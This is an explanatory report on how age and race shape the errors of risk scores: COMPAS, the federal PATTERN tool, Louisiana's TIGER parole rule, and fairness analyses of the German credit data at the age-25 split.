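Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each raw COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. Leaving race out increased the typical error of their best model from 0.506 to 0.521 for the general score and from 0.443 to 0.452 for the violence score. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

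The evidence weakens ProPublica's figures of 1.45 and 1.77, but it does not show that the true figure is 1. Including race improved the predictions slightly in all eight comparisons. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. They had no data on the education and work scale or the substance abuse scale, and they could not work out how the scores use criminal history. If scores on those two scales differ by race, a Black defendant could still score higher than a white defendant of the same age with the same record.

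They also argue that ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates fails. They reason that by adjusting for age and criminal history in its regression, ProPublica accepted that a score based only on those two factors would be fair. That doesn't follow, because an analyst can adjust for age to find out where a gap comes from without thinking that age justifies it. The false positive rates also don't depend on the regression.

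Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners and that the transformation of variables was beyond its scope. They also objected that Rudin and colleagues had left age at first arrest, which is closely related to age, in models that were supposed to exclude age, and had counted charges where COMPAS counts arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) responded in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the reply about the formula nearly confirmed that the age term is curved. They found no separate effect of age at first arrest. But when they counted arrests instead of charges, the link between the score and criminal history became clearer, so their earlier suggestion that COMPAS largely ignores criminal history now looks doubtful. They added that age–crime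 curves have changed dramatically in many parts of the United States, so a secret formula could be using an outdated curve.

### How age and race compound

ProPublica's regression includes whether each defendant was arrested again, so its weights also yield estimated error rates by age. The table shows these estimates for men with a felony charge and no priors, again counting a score of 5 or more as a flag. People with longer records would have higher false positive rates and lower false negative rates.

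| | Under 25 | 25–45 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, white | 45% | 18% | 5% |
| False positive rate, Black | 56% | 26% | 8% |
| False negative rate, white | 39% | 70% | 90% |
| False negative rate, Black | 28% | 59% | 85% |

Among men who are not rearrested, the score is more likely to wrongly flag a young white man as high risk than a 30-year-old Black man. It also fails to flag about nine in ten of the white men over 45 who are rearrested.

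If one racial group is younger than another, their false positive rates can differ even when the score treats people of the same age identically. Suppose that, among people with no new arrest, 45% of the Black group are under 25, 45% are aged 25 to 45 and 10% are older, while the white group splits 20%, 60% and 20%. (These shares are invented.) Applying the table's rates for white defendants to both groups gives a false positive rate of 29% for the Black group and 21% for the white group. Using the table's rates for Black defendants raises the Black group's rate to 38%. Roughly half of the resulting 17-point gap comes from the groups' different ages. The rest comes from differences between Black and white defendants in the same age band, some of which may reflect finer differences in age.

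Rudin and colleagues used the real data to show that a rule based only on age can produce different error rates by race. The rule predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. They suggest comparing error rates by race within each age group, and by that test the rule would not count as biased. But they also note that the test is weak because any policy aimed at young people falls more heavily on Black people when the Black population in the courts is younger.

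A court could detain fewer young defendants by setting a higher risk threshold for them. As with separate thresholds for each race, it would then release some young people who were riskier than older people it detained.

### Less to blame, but higher risk

Stevenson and Slobogin's main objection concerns sentencing, where judges consider both how dangerous a person is and how much punishment they deserve. The same traits that make young people more likely to reoffend, such as impulsiveness and a desire to please their friends, also make them less blameworthy. The US Supreme Court has barred the death penalty and mandatory life sentences without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime, partly because it considers them less culpable. Several states also have lenient sentencing rules for young adults, in some cases up to age 25.

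A judge who knows about both effects can weigh them, but Stevenson and Slobogin worry that a risk score hides one of them. A judge who sees "high risk" may not know that most of the score comes from the defendant's age, and the label also suggests bad character. That suggestion may be fair for someone who has committed several violent crimes, but not for a 19-year-old with a short record. The judge may then treat youth as a reason for blame. Stevenson and Slobogin think nobody would defend this, since youth is "a life stage that everyone passes through" and no one can control.

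They compare this with a Florida death penalty case from 1977. The trial judge accepted that the defendant's mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the murder was so brutal. The state's supreme court overturned the sentence because the illness had caused the brutality.

One argument for using age is that it predicts reoffending well. Rudin and colleagues doubt that any useful predictors would remain if tools dropped both age and criminal history. Dropping age alone would make criminal history misleading, because older people have had more time to build up a record. A 45-year-old with three arrests in three decades would look the same as a 20-year-old with three arrests in two years. If Monahan and colleagues are right that one federal tool underestimates young people's risk even with age in the formula, removing age would make that error worse.

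Everyone is young at some point, which can also count in favour of using age. A rule that is harsh on people at 20 and lenient at 50 treats each person both ways over a lifetime, which no rule based on race could do. This seems to be a good argument for small burdens, such as more frequent check-ins with a probation officer, but a much weaker one for jail. Someone jailed at 20 because of their age does not get the time back at 50, and a sentence served at 20 adds points to the next score. The argument is also weak for a group whose members are mostly young when they come into contact with the courts, because few of them benefit from the later leniency.

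Stevenson and Slobogin want tools to show which facts contributed most to a score, so that judges can decide how much weight to give youth. They do not ask courts to stop using age. A judge can already discount youth in a PSA score by subtracting the 2 points it adds, but would need the vendor's formula to do the same with COMPAS. The objection is weaker before trial, when the court has not yet found the defendant guilty and the main questions are whether they will return to court and stay out of trouble. It is strongest at sentencing and parole, where some tools, including the one federal prisons use, also add points for age.

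### What judges did in Virginia

Scores affect young defendants only to the extent that judges follow them. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied what happened after Virginia's judges adopted a risk tool. They found no change in incarceration or crime rates, and no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed, according to *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023).

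Totals like these do not show how judges treated young people with high scores. If judges had followed the tool closely, sentences would probably have become harsher for young defendants and more lenient for older ones, and these shifts could have cancelled out. The same totals could result if judges made allowances for youth, as Stevenson and Slobogin think they should, and so set aside many of the highest scores. In that case, leniency would also help explain why the tool did not reduce crime, since judges would have discarded much of the information that makes the scores predictive. Comparing the sentences of younger and older defendants with the same score, before and after the tool was introduced, would help distinguish the two explanations.

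## Prison release: risk categories in federal and Louisiana prisons

Virginia's judges could set a high score aside, but prison officials have less freedom where a legislature has written risk categories into the law on release. In US federal prisons, a prisoner's category affects how fast they earn time off and whether they can use it. In Louisiana, it determines whether they can apply for parole.

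### From points to a category

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Bureau of Prisons, which runs the federal prisons, to rate every prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. The Justice Department developed a tool for this called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), and its research agency checks the tool against new data. One such check, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), includes the full table of points. Men and women have separate scales, and each sex has one scale for any reoffending (the general scale) and another for violent reoffending. On the general scale for men, the points are:

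| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 35 if under 26, 28 at 26–29, 21 at 30–40, 14 at 41–50, 7 at 51–60, 0 if over 60 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 |
| Past escapes | 0 to 9 |
| Current offence | 5 if violent, 2 if a sex offence |
| Misconduct in prison | 0 to 9 |
| Refusing to pay restitution or support | 2 |
| Programmes completed | 0 to −12 |
| Work programmes completed | 0 to −2 |
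| Drug treatment | 0 if needed but not completed, −2 or −4 if completed, −6 if not needed |
| Education | 0 to −2 |

A total of 5 or less means minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high.

A hypothetical 29-year-old prisoner is serving a sentence for a drug offence. He gets 28 points for age and 16 for a moderate criminal record. He has a high-school diploma (−2), one minor misconduct report from more than a year ago (1) and one completed programme (−3). He needs drug treatment but has not had it (0). His total is 40, so he is medium risk. The table shows how the same man would score at other ages.

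| Age | Age points | All other items | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 35 | 12 | 47 | Medium |
| 26–29 | 28 | 12 | 40 | Medium |
| 30–40 | 21 | 12 | 33 | Low |
| 41–50 | 14 | 12 | 26 | Low |
| 51–60 | 7 | 12 | 19 | Low |
| Over 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 | Low |

His score will fall by seven points on his 30th birthday even if he does nothing. He could cross the threshold sooner by finishing a second programme (−3) or residential drug treatment (−4). But a prisoner who starts with no diploma and no treatment can remove at most 20 points through programmes, work, treatment and education. Such a prisoner gets 21 more points for age at 25 than at 41, so a 25-year-old who does all of these things still scores one point higher than an otherwise identical 41-year-old who does none of them. No man under 30 can reach the minimum category, because the lowest possible total at that age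 is 6.

### What the line at 40 costs

Under the First Step Act, prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of taking part in programmes, unless their offence disqualifies them. Those whom the tool rates minimum or low earn five more days for every 30, once two assessments in a row have shown that their risk has not risen. Over 12 periods of 30 days, the man with 40 points would earn 120 days and a man with 39 points 180. The first 365 days of credit let a prisoner start supervised release earlier. Any further credit moves them earlier to a halfway house or home confinement.

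To get the higher rate, a prisoner must score below medium on both the general and violent scales. The man in the example has 20 points on the violent scale, where the low category runs up to 24, so only his general score disqualifies him. In the sample that the National Institute of Justice studied, 2,445 men (7%) were in the same position.

A bigger disadvantage than the five days is that people in the medium and high categories cannot use the credits they earn unless the prison warden approves a petition. They have to show that they are not a danger, are unlikely to reoffend and have made a good-faith effort to lower their risk, which under the bureau's policy includes three years without misconduct. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau approved 36 of the 304 petitions it received between February 2023 and February 2025,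 all from people in the medium category. About 25,000 prisoners in the medium and high categories were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024, so few of them had petitioned.

For most people, then, the practical way to use their credits is to get their score below the line. Scores fall automatically with age, but getting into programmes is harder. GAO read the files of 16 prisoners and found that 10 had waited more than two years for at least one programme. Only 10 of the 48 programmes the bureau recognises as reducing reoffending lower the score, along with one other activity and some older courses. Prisoners on a waiting list keep earning credits, because the bureau counts any day on which they have not refused a recommended programme or otherwise lost their earning status, but waiting does not lower their score.

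Prisoners below the risk cutoff do not always get the full benefit either. GAO found that the bureau applied all earned credits towards supervised release in 98% of cases, but failed to apply all of them towards a halfway house or home confinement for 71% of the people who qualified. Staff blamed a shortage of beds and their own workload.

### How well the categories predict

The National Institute of Justice tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019, of whom 35,136 were men. The bureau did not start using the tool until January 2020, so the researchers calculated each person's score from old records. They checked who was arrested again or returned to federal custody within three years, counting arrests for drunk driving but not for other traffic offences. Because nobody in the sample had earned credits under the rule, the scores could not have influenced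 the results.

The AUC of the final score before release was 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women on the general scales, and 0.770 and 0.745 on the violent scales. These are somewhat higher than the figure of about 0.70 for COMPAS in Broward County. Reoffending on the general scales rose steeply from one category to the next:

| | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 31% | 59% | 78% |
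| Women | 7% | 34% | 56% | 70% |

If a medium or high score counts as a flag, the general scale wrongly flagged 29% of the men who did not reoffend and missed 30% of those who did. The women's scale wrongly flagged 11% of the women who did not reoffend and missed 64% of those who did, because fewer than one woman in five scored above the cutoff of 39. These rates cover everyone in the sample, including the 43% of men whose offences would have barred them from earning the extra credit.

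### The same category, different risks

The errors fell unevenly by race. For men on the general scale, the National Institute of Justice reports these results:

| | Above the line | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38% | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Black | 59% | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Native American | 65% | 41% | 25% | 83% |
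| Asian | 26% | 12% | 37% | 67% |

Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN flagged Black men more than twice as often as white men. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that its flags were about equally reliable for both races. That defence is weaker for PATTERN, which was right about 66% of the Black men it flagged and 72% of the white men. By Chouldechova's equation, the difference in reoffending rates makes the false positive rate 1.3 times as high for Black men as for white men, and the less reliable flags multiply that ratio by another 1.3. If the flags had been as reliable for Black men as for white men and had still caught the same share of Black reoffenders, the false positive rate for Black men would have been about 31% instead of 41%.

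The institute's counts also show how many men in each category reoffended:

| | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% |
| Black | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% |
| Native American | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% |
| Asian | 3% | 20% | 53% | 80% |

The scale is not calibrated, since Black men reoffended less often than white men in every category. Native American men in the low category reoffended about as often as Black men in the medium category, yet the first group gets the extra credit and the second does not. (There were only 582 Asian men and 1,421 Native American men in the sample, so some of their figures are rough.)

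The researchers also compared people with the same score. On the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The pattern was similar for women, although the result for Asian women was not statistically significant. The general scale therefore overpredicts reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, and underpredicts it for Native American people.

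Each PATTERN point raises a man's odds of reoffending by about 5% or 6%, and Black men's odds were 0.71 times those of white men with the same score. A Black man therefore has about the same risk as a white man who scores 6 or 7 points lower, a difference of about one step on the age scale. On this estimate, a Black man with 45 points is no riskier than a white man with 39, but only the white man is below the cutoff.

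The violent scale errs in the other direction. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score, so lowering every Black prisoner's scores would make the violent scale less accurate.

### Age mix and ageing

Part of the difference in scores comes from age. Among men in the sample, 10% of white prisoners were under 30 when the bureau last assessed them, compared with 21% of Black, 30% of Hispanic and 28% of Native American prisoners. Men over 50 made up 29% of white prisoners, 12% of Black prisoners and 11% of Hispanic prisoners.

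Applying the points to these shares gives an average of 15 points for age among white men, 19 among Black men and 21 among Hispanic men. The average total was 13 points higher for Black men than for white men (43 against 30). Age accounts for about 4 of those 13 points and criminal history for about 6.6. Hispanic men's average total was 4 points higher than white men's, even though they received fewer points for criminal history. Without the age item, their average would have been lower than white men's.

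The age item also affects how scores change in prison. Critics of PATTERN worried that scores would improve mostly because prisoners got older. The National Institute of Justice tested this on the 29,954 men with at least two assessments. Their average general score fell by 7.5 points between the first and the last. Ageing accounted for 2.4 of those points, or 32%, and the rest came from other items, such as completed programmes and time since the last misconduct report. Ageing accounted for 47% of the fall on the men's violent scale and 17% on the women's general scale.

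Of the men who moved to a lower risk category, 36% reoffended, compared with 47% of those who stayed in the same category and 65% of those who moved up. The institute treats this as evidence that prisoners can reduce their risk. The comparison does not show that programmes caused the difference, since men who finish programmes may already intend to stay out of trouble.

### Moving the cut-points

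In April 2022, the attorney general changed the cut-points on the general scales for men and women, but not on the violent scales. GAO describes the change as an attempt to reduce racial disparities. The National Institute of Justice writes that the change reduced the tool's racial impact, but gives no figures by race.

In the 2019 sample, for example, if the department moved the line for men from 40 to 55, only those in the high category would lose the extra credit.

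| | Black, line at 40 | White, line at 40 | Black, line at 55 | White, line at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 59% | 38% | 30% | 19% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% | 15% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 37% | 55% | 65% |
| Positive predictive value | 66% | 72% | 76% | 80% |

The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 22 percentage points to 8, although the ratio between the two rates would stay slightly above two to one. About 4,300 Black men and 2,100 white men would move below the line, of whom 55% and 63%, respectively, went on to reoffend. An error here does less harm than one in a bail decision, because the extra credit releases prisoners some weeks or months earlier than they would have left anyway. That makes a higher line easier to defend for credits than for detention.

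Moving a cut-point can change how many people from each group fall in each category, which the institute calls differential impact. People of different races with the same score would still have different risks, which the institute calls differential prediction. Wherever the line is, Black men just above it are less risky than white men just above it. The institute found that the version of PATTERN adopted in 2022 neither worsened nor solved this problem. To fix it, the department would have to choose different items, weight them differently, or set a separate line for each race.

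### Arrest as a flawed outcome

PATTERN predicts new arrests, and an arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the person does. Suppose two groups of 1,000 released prisoners behave identically, and 400 people in each commit a new crime. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest 75% of its offenders, against 50% in the second group. The records will list 300 reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second.

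The difference in policing affects the score in two ways. Developers choose the weights that best predict arrest, so anything more common in the heavily patrolled group, such as a long record of arrests and convictions, tends to earn more points. The group also has more points to begin with, because the same policing produced its earlier record. Validation doesn't reveal the problem, because researchers compare the tool's predictions with the same kind of arrests. In the example, a tool that gave everyone in the first group a 30% risk and everyone in the second a 20% risk would be calibrated to arrests, although the true risk is 40% in both.

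The institute's 6.6-point overprediction for Black men is measured against arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the general scale overstates Black men's risk of committing a crime by more than 6.6 points. Researchers believe that unequal policing affects arrests for violence less, yet Black men had more of those arrests than the violent scale predicted. The data cannot show how much of that difference policing explains. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased records.

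The department plans to predict reconviction instead. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with a data science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction for people leaving federal prison. A conviction requires a guilty plea or proof in court, so the change would exclude arrests that prosecutors dropped because the evidence was weak. If such arrests are more common among Black people, the new measure would reduce the bias.

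Counting convictions instead of arrests would not remove the effect of patrolling, because the police have to arrest someone before a court can convict them. In the example, if 80% of the arrests in both groups led to conviction, the records would show 240 reoffenders in one group and 160 in the other, the same ratio as before. Convictions also have their own biases. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention before trial leads more defendants to plead guilty, so a group that courts detain more often would have more convictions for the same conduct.

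GAO reported in January 2026 that researchers were still assessing whether they could obtain reconviction data. The bias had persisted since 2020, and overprediction had worsened for Black men and women in the latest validation, from August 2024. The law requires the department to reduce such disparities as far as possible, but its officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution. The First Step Act's requirement for an annual report to Congress expired in 2025, and GAO asked Congress to consider extending it.

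### Louisiana's line

Louisiana's tool is called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it about a decade ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the most counselling, therapy and job training to the people with the highest risk. From 2018, the parole board also considered the score as one of several factors when deciding whom to release.

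The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the conditions for parole since August 1, 2024. A prisoner needs a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the corrections department, three years without a major disciplinary offence, and a unanimous vote of the board members who hear the case. The score was previously used to give high-risk prisoners more help, but now a moderate score prevents a prisoner from getting a hearing. A companion law, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), abolished parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed from that date on. The risk rule therefore applies mainly to people who were already in prison or whose crimes are older.

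About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population.

Louisiana's score includes the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole violations. None of these factors reflects what the person has done in prison. Federal prisoners can lower their PATTERN scores by completing programmes, and they lose points as they age, but Louisiana prisoners cannot change their age at first arrest or a parole violation from decades ago.

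Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, scheduled for September 2024, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Past parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and he had violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. PATTERN's scales would give a man of his age no points for age.

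In 2021, Alonzo Allen, a prisoner with the same rating and a similar record, persuaded the board to release him. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The vote was unanimous, and nearly four years later Allen was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. One success proves little about everyone with a moderate rating, but it shows how a hearing could help the board try to work out which people in a group will reoffend, when a score can only estimate how many. The new law ends parole hearings for everyone above the cutoff. They can still ask the governor to shorten their sentence, and the parole board expects more of them to do so.

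Nobody outside the state government can easily check how often the line misclassifies people. The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about how it uses the tool. State figures show that 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences reoffended within five years. If the same rate applied to the 13,000 people above the line, roughly 7,800 of them would not reoffend.

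The evidence on race is also indirect. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, about twice their share of the state's population. Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the study of youth in COMPAS scores, argues that TIGER's factors disadvantage them. Black and white people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but police arrest Black people more often, so counting drug convictions carries that difference in arrests into the score. Counting past jobs also penalises people from places with few jobs. These are good reasons to expect a racial gap, but no figures on ratings or errors by race are available to show how large it is.

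### Why parole fell

The board paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month in the first months under the new law. ProPublica counted 858 paroles in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714.

The risk rule is only one cause of this decline. If the board had kept granting parole in 48% of hearings, as before, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles. The fall in hearings therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the drop, and the board's lower approval rate for the rest. Hearings fell partly because the risk rule led the board to cancel at least 70 between August and mid-December 2024. The stricter disciplinary rule also excluded people. Francis Abbott, the board's director, says that a 2017 law had also made many nonviolent prisoners eligible for parole, and that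 the board had already heard most of their cases by 2020. The share of prisoners convicted of violent offences rose from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report*.

A low-risk rating does not guarantee release. In 2025, the law required everyone the board paroled to be low risk, and the board granted parole in 114 of 391 cases, or 29%. A single member can block a release, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members.

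Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the risk rule, argued that it would make the system more efficient because so many prisoners with no realistic chance of release were applying that the most deserving ones had to wait. ProPublica reported that the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which weakens the claim of a growing backlog. Landry instead said that early release insulted victims and that the state was letting out violent people who went on to offend again.

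The state's own data do not support the second claim for parole. People who left prison on parole had a five-year reoffending rate of 22.2%, about half the rate of those who served their full sentences. The board cites a similar comparison as evidence that its approach works. But the board chose whom to release and presumably chose safer people, so the gap overstates the effect of parole. Now that only low-risk prisoners can get parole, parolees will probably reoffend even less often, whether or not the law prevents any crime.

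The law also delays many releases without preventing them. Many prisoners above the risk cutoff still leave early under rules that reduce sentences for good behaviour, and the parole board has no say in these releases. In 2025, the board began reviewing the cases of people who were due for this kind of release but barred from parole by the risk rule, to decide what supervision they needed. Because these prisoners leave early anyway, most of the benefit to public safety comes from the extra time they spend in prison. Each extra year costs about $37,000 per person, compared with about $2,200 for a year of parole supervision.

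### The position in 2026

The rule was still in place in 2026. *Act No. 158* (2025) extended the requirement of three years without a major disciplinary offence to other routes to parole but did not change the low-risk requirement, and the board's goals for the 2026 legislative session did not include changing it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and other legal scholars think the rule may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime, because the chance of parole was part of the original sentence and prisoners cannot improve their scores.

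Louisiana is already paying for more prisoners. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, reported that legislators approved an $816.8 million corrections budget on June 1, including raises for guards. They also reported that the governor wanted 688 more beds at the largest prison. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, predicts that the changes to parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons.

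So far the prison population has grown much less, by about 1,700 people in Landry's first two years, from about 28,000. TIGER's share of any future growth should shrink over time because the state has abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime now, whatever their score.

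## The German credit data: applicants under 25

Age counts against young people in lending as well as in recidivism scores. Much of the research on this uses the German credit data, a file of 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Only COMPAS and the Adult income data appear in more research on algorithmic fairness, according to a count that *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites. For each loan, the file records 20 facts, including the borrower's age, savings and job and the loan's size and length. It also records whether the borrower kept to the contract. 700 borrowers did and 300 did not, and researchers usually treat the 300 as defaults.

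### A threshold of one in six

*German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994) weights the two kinds of lending mistake, with 5 for accepting a bad borrower and 1 for refusing a good one. The threshold formula used earlier for bail, 1/(1 + *k*), gives 1/6 when *k* is 5, so the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above about 17%.

This threshold is strict for a dataset in which 30% of borrowers defaulted. A lender that knew nothing about its applicants would do better to refuse them all, at a cost of 700, than to approve them all, at a cost of 1,500. To get a loan, an applicant needs a record that indicates a much lower risk of default than average.

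Young applicants need a better record than older ones to reach the threshold. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 190 borrowers aged 25 or under, of whom 42.1% were bad risks, and 810 older borrowers, of whom 27.2% were. The odds of default were 80 to 110 for the young group and 220 to 590 for the older group, while the threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 5. The rest of a young applicant's file therefore has to lower the odds by a factor of 3.6 to reach the threshold, compared with 1.9 for an older applicant.

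The bell-curve method used earlier for Broward gives a rough estimate of the resulting errors. The table assumes a calibrated score with an AUC of 0.73 for young applicants and 0.79 for older ones, the values Kallus and Zhou found in this data.

| | Young, threshold 1/6 | Older, threshold 1/6 | Young, threshold 50% | Older, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 86% | 49% | 21% | 8% |
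| False negative rate | 3% | 13% | 48% | 62% |

With a threshold of one in six, the lender would refuse about 95 of the 110 young people who would repay. Raising the threshold to 50% would reduce that to about 23, but the lender would approve 175 people of all ages who default, instead of 31. By Hofmann's rule, the total cost would rise from about 540 to 940. Accuracy would still improve, from 58% to 76%, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) found a similar pattern with a real model, which was 75% accurate at a 50% threshold but earned the most profit at a much stricter one.

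The lender could also loosen the threshold for young applicants alone. With a threshold of about 34% for them, it would refuse 49% of repayers in both groups. It would approve about 41 more young people who repay and 14 more who default, which raises the total cost by about 30, or 6%. The increase is small because young applicants are less than a fifth of the file.

### Why 25

The practice of splitting this data at age 25 goes back to *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. According to *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), they found that the difference in outcomes between younger and older applicants was greatest when the data was split at that age. Of the younger borrowers, 57.9% kept to their contracts, compared with 72.8% of the older ones, a difference of about 15 percentage points.

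Other researchers then adopted the cut-off, often for data unrelated to the German bank. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* applies it to seven credit datasets. AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring bias, labels borrowers over 25 "privileged" by default. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) analysed loans from a Romanian bank. The data suggested a split at 23, but the study kept 25 so that readers could compare the results with other studies. *FairContrast* (2025) still justifies 25 as the split with the highest potential for discriminatory impact.

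Picking the age with the largest gap tends to exaggerate the gap, because chance affects which age that is. The standard error of the 15-point difference is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true difference could be much smaller.

The results also depend on which ages are grouped together. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) groups people under 25 with people over 60, which shrinks the gap to 8 points. Of those 194 people, 36.6% were bad risks, against 28.4% of the other 806. (The paper's table has its labels swapped, and these figures correct for that.) *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) uses a cut-off of 50 and treats the older applicants as the group to protect. AIF360 counts 25-year-olds as young, while Kallus and Zhou count them as older.

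Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the difference between two groups in the share of people labelled good. This measure makes sense when the label is a past decision, such as whether an employer hired someone. In the German data, the label records what the borrower did after getting the loan. The 15-point gap therefore means that young borrowers broke their contracts more often, which is not in itself evidence that the bank treated them unfairly.

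The bank may still have contributed to the gap. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta point out in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* that lenders help decide the amount and length of a loan, and that these decisions may be discriminatory. If the bank gave young people loans that were harder to repay, it caused some of their defaults, and a model trained on the data would count those defaults against later young applicants.

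### Young repayers and older defaulters

Kallus and Zhou tested the cross-group AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people from different groups against each other, on the German data, among others. As with the Broward data, they averaged a logistic regression's results over 50 random splits of the data. The table gives the chance that the model rated a borrower who repaid as safer than one who did not.

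| Pair compared | Ranked correctly | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Young repayer, young defaulter | 0.726 | 0.049 |
| Older repayer, older defaulter | 0.788 | 0.029 |
| Young repayer, older defaulter | 0.708 | 0.048 |
| Older repayer, young defaulter | 0.802 | 0.031 |
| Young repayer, any defaulter | 0.712 | 0.044 |
| Older repayer, any defaulter | 0.791 | 0.024 |

A young person who repaid had a 29% chance of ranking as riskier than an older person who defaulted, while an older person who repaid had a 20% chance of ranking as riskier than a young person who defaulted. If lenders charged interest according to the ranking, young people who repay would pay extra interest because of ranking errors more often than older people who repay.

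The evidence for this gap is weak. The difference between 0.708 and 0.802 is 0.094, with a standard error of √(0.048² + 0.031²) = 0.057 if the two estimates are independent. Independence is a fair assumption for a single test set, since the two comparisons involve different people. The gap is only 1.6 standard errors wide, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.21. The data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as the gap between Black and white defendants in Broward.

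The standard errors are about the size expected from a single test set of 300 loans, so an average over 50 splits may be steadier than they imply. But all 50 splits reuse the same 1,000 loans, which include only 80 young defaulters, and resplitting adds no more. RankBoost, the more complex model that Kallus and Zhou tried, gave 0.714 and 0.788, so the result does not depend on the type of model. This is not independent confirmation, though, because the borrowers were the same.

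Even if the gap is real, it does not suggest that the model is biased against the young. For a calibrated score, the bell-curve method predicts values of about 0.59 and 0.88 from the two groups' default rates, a gap three times as large as the measured one. Either the sample is too small to measure the gap well, or the model rates young applicants as safer, relative to older ones, than their record in this file justifies. In the second case, a lender using the model at a threshold of one in six would refuse less than the 86% of young repayers estimated above.

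### What a repair costs

Kallus and Zhou closed the gap with the S-shaped adjustment they used on the Broward scores, applied here to the young group.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young repayer, older defaulter | 0.708 | 0.753 |
| Older repayer, young defaulter | 0.802 | 0.760 |
| Overall AUC | 0.798 | 0.779 |

The loss of 0.019 in overall AUC is the largest among the four adjusted datasets, but it is probably an overestimate. The weighted average of the four within-group and cross-group values in the previous table is 0.779 before the adjustment, not 0.798, so these two figures apparently come from different runs. The same average of the adjusted values is 0.775, a loss of 0.004. The loss is small because nearly two-thirds of all pairs compare two older people, and the adjustment does not affect their order.

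The adjustment mostly moves mistakes from one group to the other. Young repayers rank behind older defaulters in 25% of pairs instead of 29%, but older repayers rank behind young defaulters in 24% instead of 20%. The original gap may be due to chance, so the adjustment may be unnecessary.

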